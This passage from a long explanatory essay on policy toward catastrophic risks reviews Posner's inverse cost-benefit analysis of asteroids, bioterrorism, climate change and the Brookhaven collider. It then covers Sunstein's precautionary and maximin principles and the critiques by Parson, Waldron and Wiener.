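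| Abrupt climate change | $1.7 billion | $67 trillion | 1 in 39,000 | 1 in 1,000 to several per cent over the century |

Governments spent about $4 million a year on the asteroid threat, almost all of it on NASA's catalogue of objects that come close to the Earth. For the largest asteroids, the probability implied by this spending is close to astronomers' estimates, so the spending looks about right. This result depends on Posner's value of $50,000 per life. If the loss is instead Wiener's $42 quadrillion, the implied probability falls to about 1 in 10 billion, and the spending looks at least a hundred times too low.

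The case is stronger for the two-kilometre asteroid. A British task force had put the chance of a strike that would kill 1.5 billion people at 1 in 250,000 a year, about 3,000 times the probability implied by the spending. At those odds, a loss of $3 quadrillion is an expected loss of $12 billion a year, against spending of $4 million. Reason's *What is Richard Posner So Afraid Of?*, a report on the same 2005 talk, gives the odds of this strike as between 1 in 50 million and 1 in 100 million. These look like the odds for the larger asteroid, but even they would make the spending roughly 8 to 15 times too low.

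Posner imagined a bioterrorist attack that killed 100 million Americans. He valued the deaths at $7 million each, or $700 trillion in total, and added $300 trillion for other suffering. The United States was spending about $2 billion a year on research to prevent such an attack. Dividing that by the total loss gives an implied yearly probability of 1 in 500,000. Posner thought the real chance was much higher but did not say how high.

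*Reason* objected that Posner had counted too little spending, since armies and intelligence services also disrupt terrorists, and ordinary medical research produces tools against engineered germs. On this broader count, *Reason* guessed that the United States was already insuring itself against a yearly probability of between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. That would require counting between $100 billion and $1 trillion a year as protection against plague, which seems far too much. Still, the objection identifies a weakness in the method, because the implied probability depends on which budget the analyst divides by the loss, and most public safety spending serves several purposes.

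Posner's climate calculation is wrong by a factor of ten. His figures imply a probability of 1 in 39,000 a year, but the book gives 1 in 388,000, and he repeated the wrong figure in his talk. Parson noticed the error. He also found that Posner had left out about $3 billion a year of American spending on energy technology, and that the disaster, if it came, would probably be some decades away. With these corrections the implied probability rises to about 1 in 10,000 a year, which is within Parson's range for the actual probability. The spending might then be about right, or as much as ten times too low.

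Posner made no such calculation for superintelligent machines. If governments had spent as much as $1 million a year on that danger, his method would have implied a probability of 1 in 600 million a year, given the dollar value he put on extinction, and he would then have had to say whether he believed that probability.

### The collider

Posner analysed the Brookhaven collider in more detail than any of the other risks, because stopping it had a clear cost. The machine cost $600 million to build and about $130 million a year to run, over an expected life of ten years. Discounted at 3 per cent, the running costs come to $1.1 billion, for a total cost of $1.7 billion. Posner guessed that the research was worth $250 million a year, or $2.1 billion over the same period at the same discount rate. Without any risk of disaster, the collider would produce a net gain of $400 million.

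Posner then assumed that the collider had a 1 in 10 million chance each year of destroying the Earth. The expected loss is one ten-millionth of $600 trillion, or $60 million a year, which comes to about $500 million over ten years after discounting. Subtracting this turns the $400 million gain into a $100 million loss. Posner therefore argued for closing the collider, at least temporarily.

The result is fragile because it changes sign at an annual risk between 1 in 12 million and 1 in 13 million. Posner chose 1 in 10 million as a figure between the findings of two safety studies. A team at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, had concluded that the risk was no more than 1 in 500 million a year. The Brookhaven team's draft gave a limit of 1 in 5 million. The team later revised this to 1 in 500,000, with alternatives ranging from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 500 billion under different assumptions.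 Both teams reasoned from the survival of the Moon, which cosmic rays have bombarded for billions of years without turning it into strange matter.

| Annual risk | Origin of the figure | Expected cost over ten years, extinction at $600 trillion | Same, at $42 quadrillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500,000 | Brookhaven, revised middle case | $10 billion | $720 billion |
| 1 in 10 million | Posner | $500 million | $36 billion |
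| 1 in 500 million | CERN | $10 million | $720 million |
| 1 in 500 billion | Brookhaven, lowest case | $10,000 | $720,000 |

Any cost above $400 million in the table makes the collider a net loss. At Posner's price for extinction, the collider is worth building under the CERN figure but a large loss under the revised Brookhaven figure. At Wiener's price, it is a loss even under the CERN figure. All these risk figures are upper limits, but Posner's calculation treats a limit as an estimate. A best guess could be much lower, and theoretical work after 2000 strengthened the case that the accident is impossible.

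Eight more years of thought about strangelets would not have made the benefit estimate more reliable either. Wiener notes that Posner called the $250 million a "wild guess", and Posner later suggested that the true value might be close to zero. If the benefit were only $200 million, the collider would barely cover its costs even with no risk at all. Posner's doubts came partly from what he called a modest version of the precautionary principle. He argued that people in rich countries gain little happiness from further wealth, so more wealth is unlikely to justify an added risk of catastrophe. Parson thought this might well be correct but found it hardly clearer than the principle Posner had criticised as "too squishy".

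Posner's recommendation to close the collider also conflicts with his own figures. By 2004 Brookhaven had already spent the $600 million on construction and could not recover it. On his estimates, each further year of operation would bring $250 million in benefits for $130 million in running costs and $60 million in risk, a net gain of $60 million. His figures would have counted against the collider only before construction began, when the $600 million was still unspent.

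Posner anticipated the objection that the collider had already run for four years without harm. He replied that this was almost no evidence of safety, and he was right, because four safe years would have been nearly certain even if the annual risk were 1 in 10 million. His complaint about the safety review was also fair, since Brookhaven had chosen all four reviewers, and each arguably stood to gain professionally if the collider succeeded. When the laboratory proposed an upgrade that would make collisions far more frequent, Posner recommended postponing it. He based this on a looser method, the "tolerable windows" approach, which looks for a range of measures that are neither grossly inadequate nor grossly excessive when nobody can calculate the best one.

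### Totals and margins

Parson's main technical objection applies to all four cases. Inverse cost-benefit analysis compares total spending with the total expected loss, but a sensible government bases its spending on what the next dollar would achieve. It should spend nothing on a risk that no available measure can reduce, however terrible the disaster, and only a small sum on a risk which that sum would remove.

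The mathematics is short. Suppose that the probability of disaster falls as spending rises according to

P(E) = k · E^(−a)

where k is a constant and a measures how well spending works, so that a 1 per cent increase in spending lowers the probability by a per cent. The government wants to minimise its spending plus the expected loss, E + P(E) · L. At the minimum, one more dollar of spending reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar, which gives

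E = a · P · L

Posner's formula, E = P · L, sets spending equal to the expected loss, which is correct only when a equals 1. When spending does little to reduce the risk, a is small and the best amount to spend is a small fraction of the expected loss.

Parson tolerated this as a rule of thumb because Posner used it only to compare numbers that are very far apart. The corrected formula shows how far apart they must be. For the two-kilometre asteroid, the expected loss is $12 billion a year and spending is $4 million, so the spending is right only if a is about 1/3,000, meaning that doubling the budget would leave the risk almost unchanged. That could be true of telescopes alone, since finding an asteroid saves few people if nobody can deflect it, and Parson notes that nobody was spending anything on deflection. But that is a reason to develop a means of deflection, so the case for spending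 more on the asteroid threat as a whole still holds.

If Parson's range of probabilities for bioterrorism is right and the $2 billion is the relevant budget, the spending is enough only if a is between 0.0002 and 0.02. This also favours Posner, but less securely, because both the probability and the budget are disputed. In the climate case, the corrected numbers are close together, so the value of a matters a great deal and the method gives no clear answer.

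### What the numbers can support

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, who studied risk and judgment, thought the book's weakest point was unavoidable. In *Thinking about the indeterminate* (2005), he asked how anyone can know that society is doing too little about some risks and too much about others without knowing how large they are. He complained that Posner passed over this question quickly and gave more space to how much to spend on a threat once we have decided it is real.

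Inverse cost-benefit analysis partly answers him. It requires only a judgement of whether the probability is higher than 1 in 750 million, which people can sometimes make without being able to estimate the probability itself. The method is therefore persuasive when the implied probability is far below any reasonable estimate, as with the two-kilometre asteroid. It helps much less with strangelets, because the published limits differ by a factor of ten million and Posner's conclusion depends on which one he picks.

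Fischhoff also often read the psychological research differently from Posner, who seemed to him to give strong and weak sources equal weight. Fischhoff still valued the attempt to make people consider many unlikely disasters together. About one car trip in five million ends in a fatal accident, yet about one American in 100 dies in a traffic accident, because small risks add up over many trips. Similarly, a society that ignores improbable catastrophes one at a time may be running a considerable total risk.

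Other reviewers doubted that cost-benefit analysis should have a central role. Lisa Heinzerling, in *The Accidental Environmentalist* (2005), thought the book could be split into two, a very good one on catastrophic risks and the limits of the prevailing methods, and a disappointing one that clung to those methods. The political scientist Graham Allison, in a review excerpted in the Complete Review's *Catastrophe*, found Posner's conclusions unpersuasive because of his "heroic but arbitrary assumptions". Parson took a middle position. He thought cost-benefit analysis suited asteroids and climate change, where the aim is to buy public safety at a reasonable price. He thought strangelets and bioterrorism raised questions about what kind of society people want, which could not be answered by adding up what individuals would pay.

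Parson is right that a calculation cannot decide whether humanity should give up a branch of science. But governments already put a price on such research, as Washington did by spending about $750 million a year on particle physics. A calculation can at least show what a decision implies. At an annual risk of 1 in 10 million and Wiener's $42 quadrillion, the collider's research would have to be worth more than $4 billion a year to justify running it. Someone who wants to keep the collider open then has to defend either the value of the research or a lower estimate of the risk.

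Posner's case holds up in a narrower form than he claimed, but it is still important. Spending on asteroids was far too low on almost any assumptions, spending on engineered plagues was probably too low, and governments had given neither subject much thought. Parson agreed that these risks deserved more attention and considered drawing attention to them the book's main contribution. Posner's larger claim, that one simple framework can guide decisions about all such risks, fails. He did not follow the framework consistently himself, and he set out his proposals on climate change and terrorism without it.

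### Posner's proposals

Parson's other major objection was that the calculations show at most that governments should do more, without showing what they should do. Posner did make many recommendations, for discussion rather than immediate adoption. They include better asteroid detection, a tax on greenhouse gas emissions to encourage cleaner technology, and several institutional changes.

Posner proposed a review of the catastrophic risks of new scientific projects before they go ahead. St. Cyr (2006), in a review for the *Natural Resources Journal*, describes this as a review by Congress and mentions a centre where specialists from several disciplines would assess such risks and plan responses. The collider shows why Posner wanted this, since the laboratory that wished to run the experiment had appointed the people who judged its safety. His proposal would restore, for science projects only,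 something like the worst-case analysis that American agencies had to do until 1986. Posner hoped that neutral experts would compare the risk with the benefits, which the old rule did not require agencies to do in dollars.

Posner also thought that lawyers and judges knew too little science to deal with these risks, and he wanted law students to show competence in a natural science. He proposed a science court, in which a judge with scientific training would sit without a jury and question neutral experts around a table.

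Posner wanted two new international agencies because no country can control these dangers alone. One, under the United Nations, would enforce environmental treaties. The other would set security standards for laboratories that handle dangerous germs, keep dangerous people away from them, and regulate the publication of research that could help make weapons. This second agency might belong to the World Health Organization or Interpol. Stone doubted an environmental agency could work, because no sovereign power would enforce its rules against a country like the United States. He thought strict limits on car emissions in California might achieve more by pushing manufacturers to build cleaner cars for every market.

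Posner's most contentious proposals concerned terrorism. He favoured wider police powers and some reduction in civil liberties, and argued that civil libertarians underestimated how much freedom would be lost after a successful attack. Parson agreed that a catastrophic attack would probably lead to far harsher restrictions than anyone was proposing. But he pointed out that Posner had not counted the harm to liberty, which was among the main costs of his recommendations. Parson thought some new limits on liberty might be justified, but the evidence for them would often have to stay secret, and he did not know whom to trust with the decision.

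## Sunstein's precautionary principle for catastrophes, 2005–2007

Sunstein had objected that the strong precautionary principle gives no guidance, because regulation creates risks of its own. He still proposed a narrow "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for the most serious risks in his book *Laws of Fear* (2005). He developed the idea in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), an article in the *Cornell Law Review*, and in *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007), a book for general readers. Posner had worked back from what governments spend to the odds of a catastrophe, but Sunstein also wanted advice for officials who cannot estimate the odds.

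The Rio Declaration covers "serious or irreversible damage" in a single principle, but damage can be one without the other. The extinction of one beetle species is irreversible but not catastrophic, while a country may rebuild within a generation after a catastrophic flood. Sunstein therefore wrote separate principles for catastrophic and irreversible harms.

### Paying to keep a choice open

Sunstein (2008) points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that every loss is irreversible in one sense. A man who plays tennis instead of working never gets the afternoon back, and a five-year delay to an Alaskan oil project means five years without the oil. A precautionary principle that covered all such losses would cover everything, so Sunstein narrows it using the financial concept of an option.

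An investor can pay a small sum today for the right to buy a share at $50 at any time in the next six months. If the price rises to $70, she uses the right and gains $20 a share, less what she paid for the right. If the price falls, she loses only what she paid. Someone who buys land with a gold deposit too costly to mine has a similar right, since he can start digging if the cost of extraction falls. Both pay to keep a choice open until they know more, and the option value is what keeping it open is worth to them.

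Suppose a government could earn $100 million by building a dam in a wild valley. The untouched valley is equally likely to be worth $160 million or $20 million, and biologists will find out which within a year. The average is $90 million, so an official who compares averages builds the dam. An official who waits can build if the valley is worth $20 million and leave it alone if it is worth $160 million. That policy is worth $130 million on average, $30 million more than building at once, so waiting is better if the delay costs less than $30 million.

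The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher had made this argument about wild land in 1974. Sunstein turned it into a rule for regulators, the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle. Under it, regulators facing an irreversible harm of unknown size or likelihood should spend something now to keep the ability to prevent it later. American law already contained parts of this idea. The National Environmental Policy Act requires impact statements to cover any resources a project would permanently use up, and courts have insisted that agencies write the statement before committing those resources.

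Sunstein's main example is climate change. Some greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for centuries. The projections he used put warming by 2100 between 1.8 and 4.0°C, and the damage at any given temperature was also uncertain. One school of thought recommended research first and large cuts in emissions later, an approach Sunstein calls "wait and learn". The economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer had calculated in 2000 that delaying cuts for ten years would lose only a "trivially small" amount. People who worry about irreversibility prefer to "act, then learn", because nobody can quickly remove the gases if the damage turns out to be at the high end. On their view, early cuts are worth paying for because they preserve the option of keeping warming lower.

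The dam example depends on knowing that the odds were even and that the biologists would report within a year. Sunstein's principle is meant for regulators who don't know the odds and so cannot calculate what the option is worth. They can still tell that it is worth something if they expect to learn more and only one of their choices is final. Waiting has no option value if they will learn nothing new before they have to decide.

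*Two Conceptions* adds a second meaning of irreversibility, from environmental ethics. On this view, some losses differ in kind from a loss of money, though they are not infinitely bad. When a species dies out, people may accept that a certain sum would have been too much to spend on saving it and still deny that the sum would make up for its absence. Sunstein thinks option value fits climate change best and the ethical meaning fits extinction best. The ethical meaning concerns how to think about the loss and does not determine how much a regulator should spend.

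### Irreversible losses on both sides

Sunstein acknowledged that precautions can be irreversible too, which complicates the option argument. A company that installs equipment to comply with a rule usually cannot get its money back if the rule proves unnecessary. Economists call such spending a sunk cost.

Suppose that equipment to remove a pollutant costs $100 million. The pollutant is equally likely to be harmless or to cause $220 million of damage, which the equipment would prevent. The expected benefit is $110 million, so the equipment passes an ordinary cost-benefit test by $10 million. If scientists will settle the question within a year, a government that waits will spend the money only if the pollutant proves harmful. Its expected gain is then half of $120 million, or $60 million, which is $50 million more than if it acts at once. It should wait unless another year of pollution would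 do more than $50 million of expected damage. The arithmetic is the same as for the dam, but here it supports delaying the regulation.

In an early version of *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein warns that irreversible harms are "sometimes on all sides of social problems". A country that refuses to build nuclear power stations, to avoid waste that lasts for millennia, may instead burn coal and emit carbon dioxide that stays in the air for centuries. Irreversibility alone cannot settle such a choice. Sunstein had criticised the strong precautionary principle on similar grounds, since the mere existence of risk cannot settle a choice when every option carries some risk.

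This leaves the principle as advice to compare acting now with waiting. For climate change, a government would ask how much money it would sink into power stations and factories by acting, and how much warming it would lock in by waiting. Economists can accept the principle and still disagree about the answer. In practice, the principle makes officials consider how much either choice would limit their ability to change course later, which they often leave out.

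### Three strengths of the catastrophe principle

The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle is the more ambitious of the two. Sunstein gave three reasons for it in a companion article, *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006). People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses. Politicians delay precautions that cost money now and bring benefits in the distant future. Some dangers involve uncertainty in Frank Knight's sense, where nobody can assign probabilities. These reasons support versions of the principle that differ in strength.

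The mildest version of Sunstein's principle asks regulators only to follow expected value, even when the worst case is very unlikely. He compares three risks, each with an expected toll of 200 deaths. One is a certainty of 200 deaths, and another is a one-in-a-million chance of 200 million deaths. At $6 million for each death avoided, a government should be willing to spend up to $1.2 billion to remove any one of the three. Officials are likely to act on the certainty and to treat the remote chance as if it were zero.

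This version is ordinary cost-benefit analysis and differs from Posner's position mainly in name. It is precautionary only compared with what governments usually do. A legislator who dislikes precaution on principle could accept it, but it would still change policy considerably. By Posner's figures, the expected loss from middle-sized asteroids was about 3,000 times the spending on them.

The middle version adds a premium for catastrophe, on the ground that social damage grows faster than the number of deaths. A country that loses 200 million people may also lose its government, its hospitals, its harvest and much of its practical knowledge, whereas one that loses 200 people to accidents carries on as before. Sunstein calls these further effects "social amplification". If they make the damage from the larger disaster five times that of the deaths alone, a one-in-a-million chance of that disaster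 has an expected cost of $6 billion instead of $1.2 billion.

Posner had applied a premium of this kind without using the name. In his plague case, the allowance for other suffering raised the cost of the deaths by about 43 per cent. Nobody has a record from which to check that figure or the fivefold one. Such a premium may also count the same harm twice, because some of the amplification consists of further deaths, from famine or untreated disease, that a careful analyst would already have included in the total. The argument for some premium is still strong, because it would be surprising if the millionth death in a single event did no more damage to the survivors' society than the first.

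The strongest version of the principle applies under Knightian uncertainty, when regulators can describe the worst outcome of each policy but cannot say how likely any of them is. They then cannot calculate an expected value or add a premium to it. Sunstein argues that in this situation they should consider choosing the policy that removes the worst of the worst cases, a rule called maximin that has a poor reputation among economists. In *Laws of Fear* he had already given this argument as one reason for aggressive measures against global warming, since the risks might be catastrophic and scientists could not assign probabilities to the worst scenarios.

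### When maximin makes sense

The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known objection to maximin in 1975. A man in New York has two offers, a dull and badly paid job in the city and an excellent one in Chicago. He would have to fly to Chicago, and the plane might crash. The worst outcome of going is death and the worst outcome of staying is a dull job, so a man who follows maximin stays. By the same reasoning he would never cross a street or drive over a bridge.

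The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives a numerical example of maximin that involves no catastrophe. One option is worth 7 if things go well and 6 if they go badly. The other is worth 15 or 5. Someone who follows maximin takes the first, because its worst outcome is better. If the chance of things going well is 99 per cent, the first option is worth 6.99 on average and the second 14.9. The first has the higher average only if the chance of things going badly is above eight in nine.

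In both examples, Harsanyi's objection relies on knowing the odds. Airlines keep records of crashes, so the traveller can see that the danger is tiny. Harsanyi therefore shows that maximin is a bad rule for risks, meaning dangers with known probabilities. A defender can concede those cases and keep the rule for situations where the probabilities are unknown.

The philosopher John Rawls had defended maximin in that limited way in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He imagined people choosing the basic rules of their society without knowing what position they would hold in it, and argued that they would make the worst position as good as possible. He thought maximin reasonable only when the choosers have no reliable knowledge of the probabilities, care little for anything they might gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees, and could hardly accept some of the possible outcomes of the options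 they reject.

Stephen Gardiner, a philosopher who works on climate ethics, brought these conditions into the debate about precaution in 2006. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he called the result the "Rawlsian Core Precautionary Principle" and argued that it fits the cases in which almost everyone agrees that precaution is right. His everyday example is buying insurance. A family that insures its house gives up a sum it will hardly miss to avoid an outcome it could not bear. Gardiner thought that people on both sides of the climate change debate could accept the principle, and that they disagreed mostly about whether the conditions hold, for instance about which outcomes are unacceptable.

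Gardiner added a fourth condition, that the outcomes must be in some adequate sense "realistic". Without it, anyone could block any policy by inventing a dreadful enough consequence, the problem American agencies had with worst-case analysis before 1986. But this condition is hard to reconcile with the first, because a regulator who knows nothing about the probabilities seems to have no way to tell realistic outcomes from fanciful ones.

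The two can be reconciled up to a point, because people often have reason to take a possibility seriously even when they can't estimate its probability. David Resnik, a bioethicist, proposed that scientists judge whether a threat is plausible by asking whether it is coherent, has precedents or close analogies, and would explain anything. The collapse of an ice sheet does well on these tests, since geologists have evidence that ice sheets have collapsed before. A new kind of machine or organism has no such record, so the tests help much less. Two honest panels could disagree about whether a danger was realistic, and under Gardiner's principle the choice of policy would depend on that judgment.

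Other rules besides maximin also work without probabilities. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson used the example of a lake that seems to be dying, for reasons nobody fully understands. Scientists could add iron acetate to the water, but this would harm animals that drink there. The death of the lake counts as −12 and the harm to the animals as −5, and there are three opinions about what the iron would do.

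| | The iron saves the lake | The lake recovers anyway | The lake dies anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

The worst result of adding iron is −17 and the worst result of doing nothing is −12, so maximin recommends doing nothing. Another rule, minimax regret, compares each result with the best one possible if the same opinion were true. An official who adds the iron will regret it by at most 5, while one who does nothing may regret it by 7, if the iron would have saved the lake. Minimax regret therefore recommends adding the iron. Hansson thought that precaution means avoiding the worst, and preferred maximin. The economists Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke preferred minimax regret because it gives some weight to benefits lost under a cautious policy.

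People who want to save the lake could call either choice precautionary. *There is no core to precaution* (2009), a direct reply to Gardiner, uses everyday practices from navigation to argue that no single decision rule captures precaution and that it makes little sense to rank precautionary principles as weaker or stronger. Martin Peterson showed that precautionary rules conflict with other requirements that many people place on rational choice. Defenders answered that his results did not apply to cases without probabilities or cases in which the outcomes cannot all be compared. Rush Stewart's *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (2024) proves that the conflict extends to those cases, so anyone who adopts such a rule has to give up one of the other requirements.

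### Four objections

Sunstein took over the conditions of Rawls and Gardiner, and then considered four objections to using maximin in regulation.

Sunstein gives most weight to the objection that the argument is trivial. If people care very little about what they lose by removing a terrible danger, of course they should remove it. Nobody needs a theory to see that it is worth paying $1 to avoid a possible catastrophe of unknown probability. But real disputes are rarely like this. Large cuts in greenhouse gases would raise the price of petrol and electricity, and he expected them to cause some increase in unemployment and poverty. A government cannot say it cares little about those things.

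Sunstein responds by loosening the condition about gains. He argues that maximin can be reasonable even when removing the worst case has a substantial cost, as long as that cost is much smaller than the harm of the catastrophe. This keeps the rule from being trivial, but makes it easier to dispute than Gardiner's principle, because a regulator has to decide how much cost is too much.

Many economists object that maximin implies infinite risk aversion. A risk-averse person accepts a lower average outcome in return for more security, but only someone with unlimited aversion, which nobody has, would consider the worst outcome alone. Sunstein replies that this objection assumes what is in dispute, because risk aversion describes how people treat gambles whose odds they know. A person who avoids the worst outcome because she does not know the odds may not be willing to give up everything to avoid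 a danger she knows has a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring.

That reply holds only if uncertainty exists. Milton Friedman was among the economists who denied that it does, arguing that every choice to bet or refrain reveals a probability. Sunstein answers that a probability obtained this way may not be worth acting on. He borrows an example from the social theorist Jon Elster. A political scientist could, if pressed, state the probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but no sensible person would base a decision on the figure. John Maynard Keynes had made the same point in 1937, writing that "we simply do not know" about such matters as the prospect of a European war or the price of copper 20 years ahead.

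The remaining objection is that uncertainty exists but regulators rarely face it. They may not know whether the chance of an accident is 2 per cent or 4, but they can usually rule out 50. Sunstein accepts much of this, which limits the strongest version of his principle to a few problems. He thinks the worst climate scenarios may be among them. For other problems, a regulator who has a range of probabilities should use it. If the chance of a disaster that would kill a million people is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is between 100 and 1,000 lives. At $6 million a life, that justifies spending at least $600 million. Applying maximin here would ignore what the regulator knows about the probability.

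Two of the four objections therefore leave maximin intact, and the other two narrow the cases where it applies. The rarity objection matters most in practice, because maximin seems most attractive for the disasters that scientists have studied least, and more study usually produces at least a rough range of probabilities.

### A cost-benefit test for maximin

Sunstein argues that whether a government should eliminate the worst case depends on how much worse it is than the other bad outcomes and on what the government would lose by eliminating it.

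He illustrates this with two options whose outcomes have unknown probabilities. The first has a best outcome of 10 and a worst of −5, and the second has a best outcome of 15 and a worst of −6. Maximin favours the first. If 15 is much better than 10 and −6 is only slightly worse than −5, it is hard to see why anyone should follow the rule. The rule looks far more attractive if the difference between −5 and −6 is one of life and death. A crude cost-benefit analysis is thus possible without probabilities, as long as people can say how much better or worse each outcome is rather than only rank the outcomes.

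Applying the test to Harsanyi's traveller means comparing a career in a dull job with dying. Death is far worse, so if he had no idea whether one flight in three crashed or one in ten million, staying at home would be reasonable. But crash records show that crashes are very rare, so he should go to Chicago.

The test can fail when there are catastrophes on both sides. If banning a technology might itself lead to a famine, a regulator who removes one worst case creates another and can only compare their sizes. If the two are about equally terrible, Sunstein's questions give no answer. Critics could say that the test therefore has the same defect as the strong precautionary principle, but they would be only partly right, since many policies have one worst case that is far worse than the other.

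Sunstein also does not say how large a loss is too large, and it is hard to see how he could without probabilities. Suppose that removing an uncertain danger to a million lives would cost $50 billion. At $6 million a life, the disaster would be a loss of $6 trillion, so the measure is worthwhile if the probability of disaster is above 1 in 120. An official who goes ahead is acting as if the probability were at least that high. This is Posner's inverse method, and it can be applied to anyone who uses Sunstein's test. Even if the official refuses to believe the number, she can hardly avoid asking whether it is absurd.

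By 2007, Sunstein had moved some distance from his attack on precaution, though less far than the names of his principles suggest. He wanted governments to take remote catastrophes seriously at their expected value, to add something for how great disasters spread, and to consider removing the worst case when nobody can estimate the odds and the cost is bearable. He still compared costs and benefits at each stage. City Journal's *Worst-Case Scenarios, by Cass R. Sunstein* observed that the book does not clearly answer whether it would be worth invading Pakistan to keep its nuclear weapons from terrorists, or spending $50 billion to restore the barrier islands of the southern American coast, but valued it as a warning against people who seem to have all the answers.

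Sunstein later became more sceptical of maximin. In *Maximin* (2020) he called it "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" in general, but gave four conditions under which it is attractive. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, which mentions artificial intelligence, he stressed that removing a worst case may also remove enormous benefits.

### The one per cent doctrine and the question of who pays

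The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron reviewed *Worst-Case Scenarios* in the London Review of Books in April 2008. He began with Vice-President Dick Cheney, who had adopted something like maximin. In November 2001 Cheney learned that a former chairman of Pakistan's atomic energy commission had met Osama bin Laden a month before the September attacks. According to the journalist Ron Suskind, Cheney said that if there was a one per cent chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaida to get a nuclear weapon, the government had to treat it as a certainty "in terms of our response".

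A one per cent chance of an attack that would kill 100,000 people is an expected loss of 1,000 lives, or $6 billion at Sunstein's figure of $6 million per life. Cheney's doctrine treats that chance as a certainty, which raises the expected loss to $600 billion. This amounts to a catastrophe premium of 100, applied without any argument that the attack would do 100 times the damage of the deaths alone.

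Waldron agreed with Sunstein that the doctrine ignores the possible downsides of the response, including the new dangers it creates. According to Waldron, some officials sincerely defended the invasion of Iraq as a precaution against weapons they thought possible, but it killed tens or hundreds of thousands of Iraqis and led to an occupation that left the United States unable to use force elsewhere.

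Waldron complained that Sunstein says too little about justice. The book's long second chapter defends the American refusal to ratify the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gases, by counting only the costs and benefits to Americans. Cutting emissions would be expensive for the United States, and the worst effects of warming would fall on other countries. Sunstein conceded that this might be the wrong calculation morally, and wrote that emissions could be seen as a kind of tort, a wrong for which those who cause the damage ought to pay. Waldron thought this question of responsibility should have been central to the book, and found Sunstein's treatment of it "perfunctory or, at best, sporadic".

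He made the same complaint about the value of a statistical life. A poor person who does not have $100,000 cannot pay that much to escape a 10 per cent chance of dying from cancer, so the regulators' method values her life at less than $1 million. Sunstein's defence is that nobody should have to pay more for protection than they think it is worth. When a government removes a carcinogen from the water supply, the water companies pass the cost on to their customers, so a rule that overvalues safety makes the people it is supposed to help pay too much for it.

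Valuing lives by what people would pay for protection works well for drinking water, where the same households pay and benefit. It does not work for a catastrophe that one group imposes on another. A family in Bangladesh that loses its land to the sea does not pay American electricity bills, and what it could pay for protection has no bearing on what the people who caused the flood owe it. The value placed on a life also makes a large difference to Sunstein's own principle. At $6 million a life, a risk that costs 200 expected lives justifies spending $1.2 billion. At $300,000, which the method might well produce for a poor country, it justifies $60 million, and a catastrophe there would need a premium of 20 to receive the same protection.

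## Why rare disasters are neglected, 2005–2016

Posner and Sunstein both gave governments reasons to spend more on remote catastrophes. Posner's explanation for why they spend so little was mostly psychological. As Fischhoff summarised it, people can easily picture these disasters, since films are full of them, but they struggle to take an event seriously when no historical record gives its frequency. Wiener added political and legal causes. Martin Weitzman, an economist at Harvard, argued that economists' methods hid the worst outcomes.

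### The tragedy of the uncommons

Wiener's 2005 review of *Catastrophe* also covered *Collapse*, in which the biologist Jared Diamond described societies that ruined themselves by using up their forests and other resources. Diamond's cases resemble the "tragedy of the commons", in which each user of a shared resource gains by taking more, but together they destroy it. Wiener thought people often solve this problem because users can see a resource running out as prices rise, and they have time to agree on limits. Governments similarly agreed on limits to protect the ozone layer in the Montreal Protocol.

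Wiener coined the phrase "tragedy of the uncommons" for the rare catastrophes Posner wrote about. An asteroid or an engineered plague may strike suddenly, without gradually worsening signs of trouble, and leave little or no chance to respond.

Wiener saw two difficulties in acting on Posner's advice. The first is choosing among the dangers. The lower the probability a government is willing to consider, the more catastrophes it can imagine, and their number approaches infinity as the probability approaches zero. Anyone who also puts an infinite value on the survival of life has to multiply an infinitesimal probability by an infinite loss, which gives no way to decide what to tackle first. Separating "real" dangers from fanciful ones does not solve the problem, because it tends to dismiss dangers for being improbable, the habit Posner wanted to break. Wiener proposed asking whether each danger's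 probability times its harm, plus a premium for risk aversion, justifies some cost of prevention.

If the loss from extinction is finite, even an endless list of extinction scenarios has a limited total expected loss. Humanity can die out only once, so the probabilities of all the scenarios add up to at most one, and the total expected loss cannot exceed the price put on extinction. Examining so many scenarios still has a cost. If the loss is infinite, the limit disappears, a problem philosophers later discussed as Pascal's mugging.

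The other difficulty is that preventing one catastrophe may cause another. The greenhouse gas taxes Posner proposed might push the world towards nuclear fusion, which could carry a tiny risk of its own. An attempt to deflect an asteroid might break it into many pieces that are more likely to hit the Earth. Wiener also thought that invading Iraq to disarm terrorists might lead more people to become terrorists and cause chaos in which someone stole biological weapons.

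A measure might lower the yearly chance of extinction from one cause by one in a million and raise it from another by two in a million. An official who rounds small side effects down to zero would approve it, even though it adds twice as much risk as it removes. Wiener called it "ironic and mistaken" to neglect such side effects in a programme whose purpose is to stop neglecting small chances of disaster. As with ordinary risks, he wanted governments to weigh the whole portfolio of risks and look for risk-superior moves.

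### Three causes of neglect

In *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, Wiener (2016) developed the phrase into a theory and named three causes of neglect. He also presented the theory in a public lecture at Cambridge.

He called the first the "unavailability heuristic", the reverse side of the availability heuristic that Sunstein had stressed. Nobody remembers an event that has never happened, so voters who want levees after a flood do not demand protection from a strangelet.

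This seems to conflict with research, some of it by Slovic, that found people sometimes neglect routine risks and overrate rare and dreaded ones. Wiener had acknowledged this research in 2005. In a well-known experiment from 1978, people greatly overestimated how often rare causes of death occur. But a cause of death that is rare for any one person may still kill somebody every week and appear in the news each time. A catastrophe that is rare for the whole world does not get such regular coverage. The two findings are therefore compatible, but they predict opposite reactions to a danger that is both unprecedented and frightening. A popular film might be enough to determine which reaction people have.

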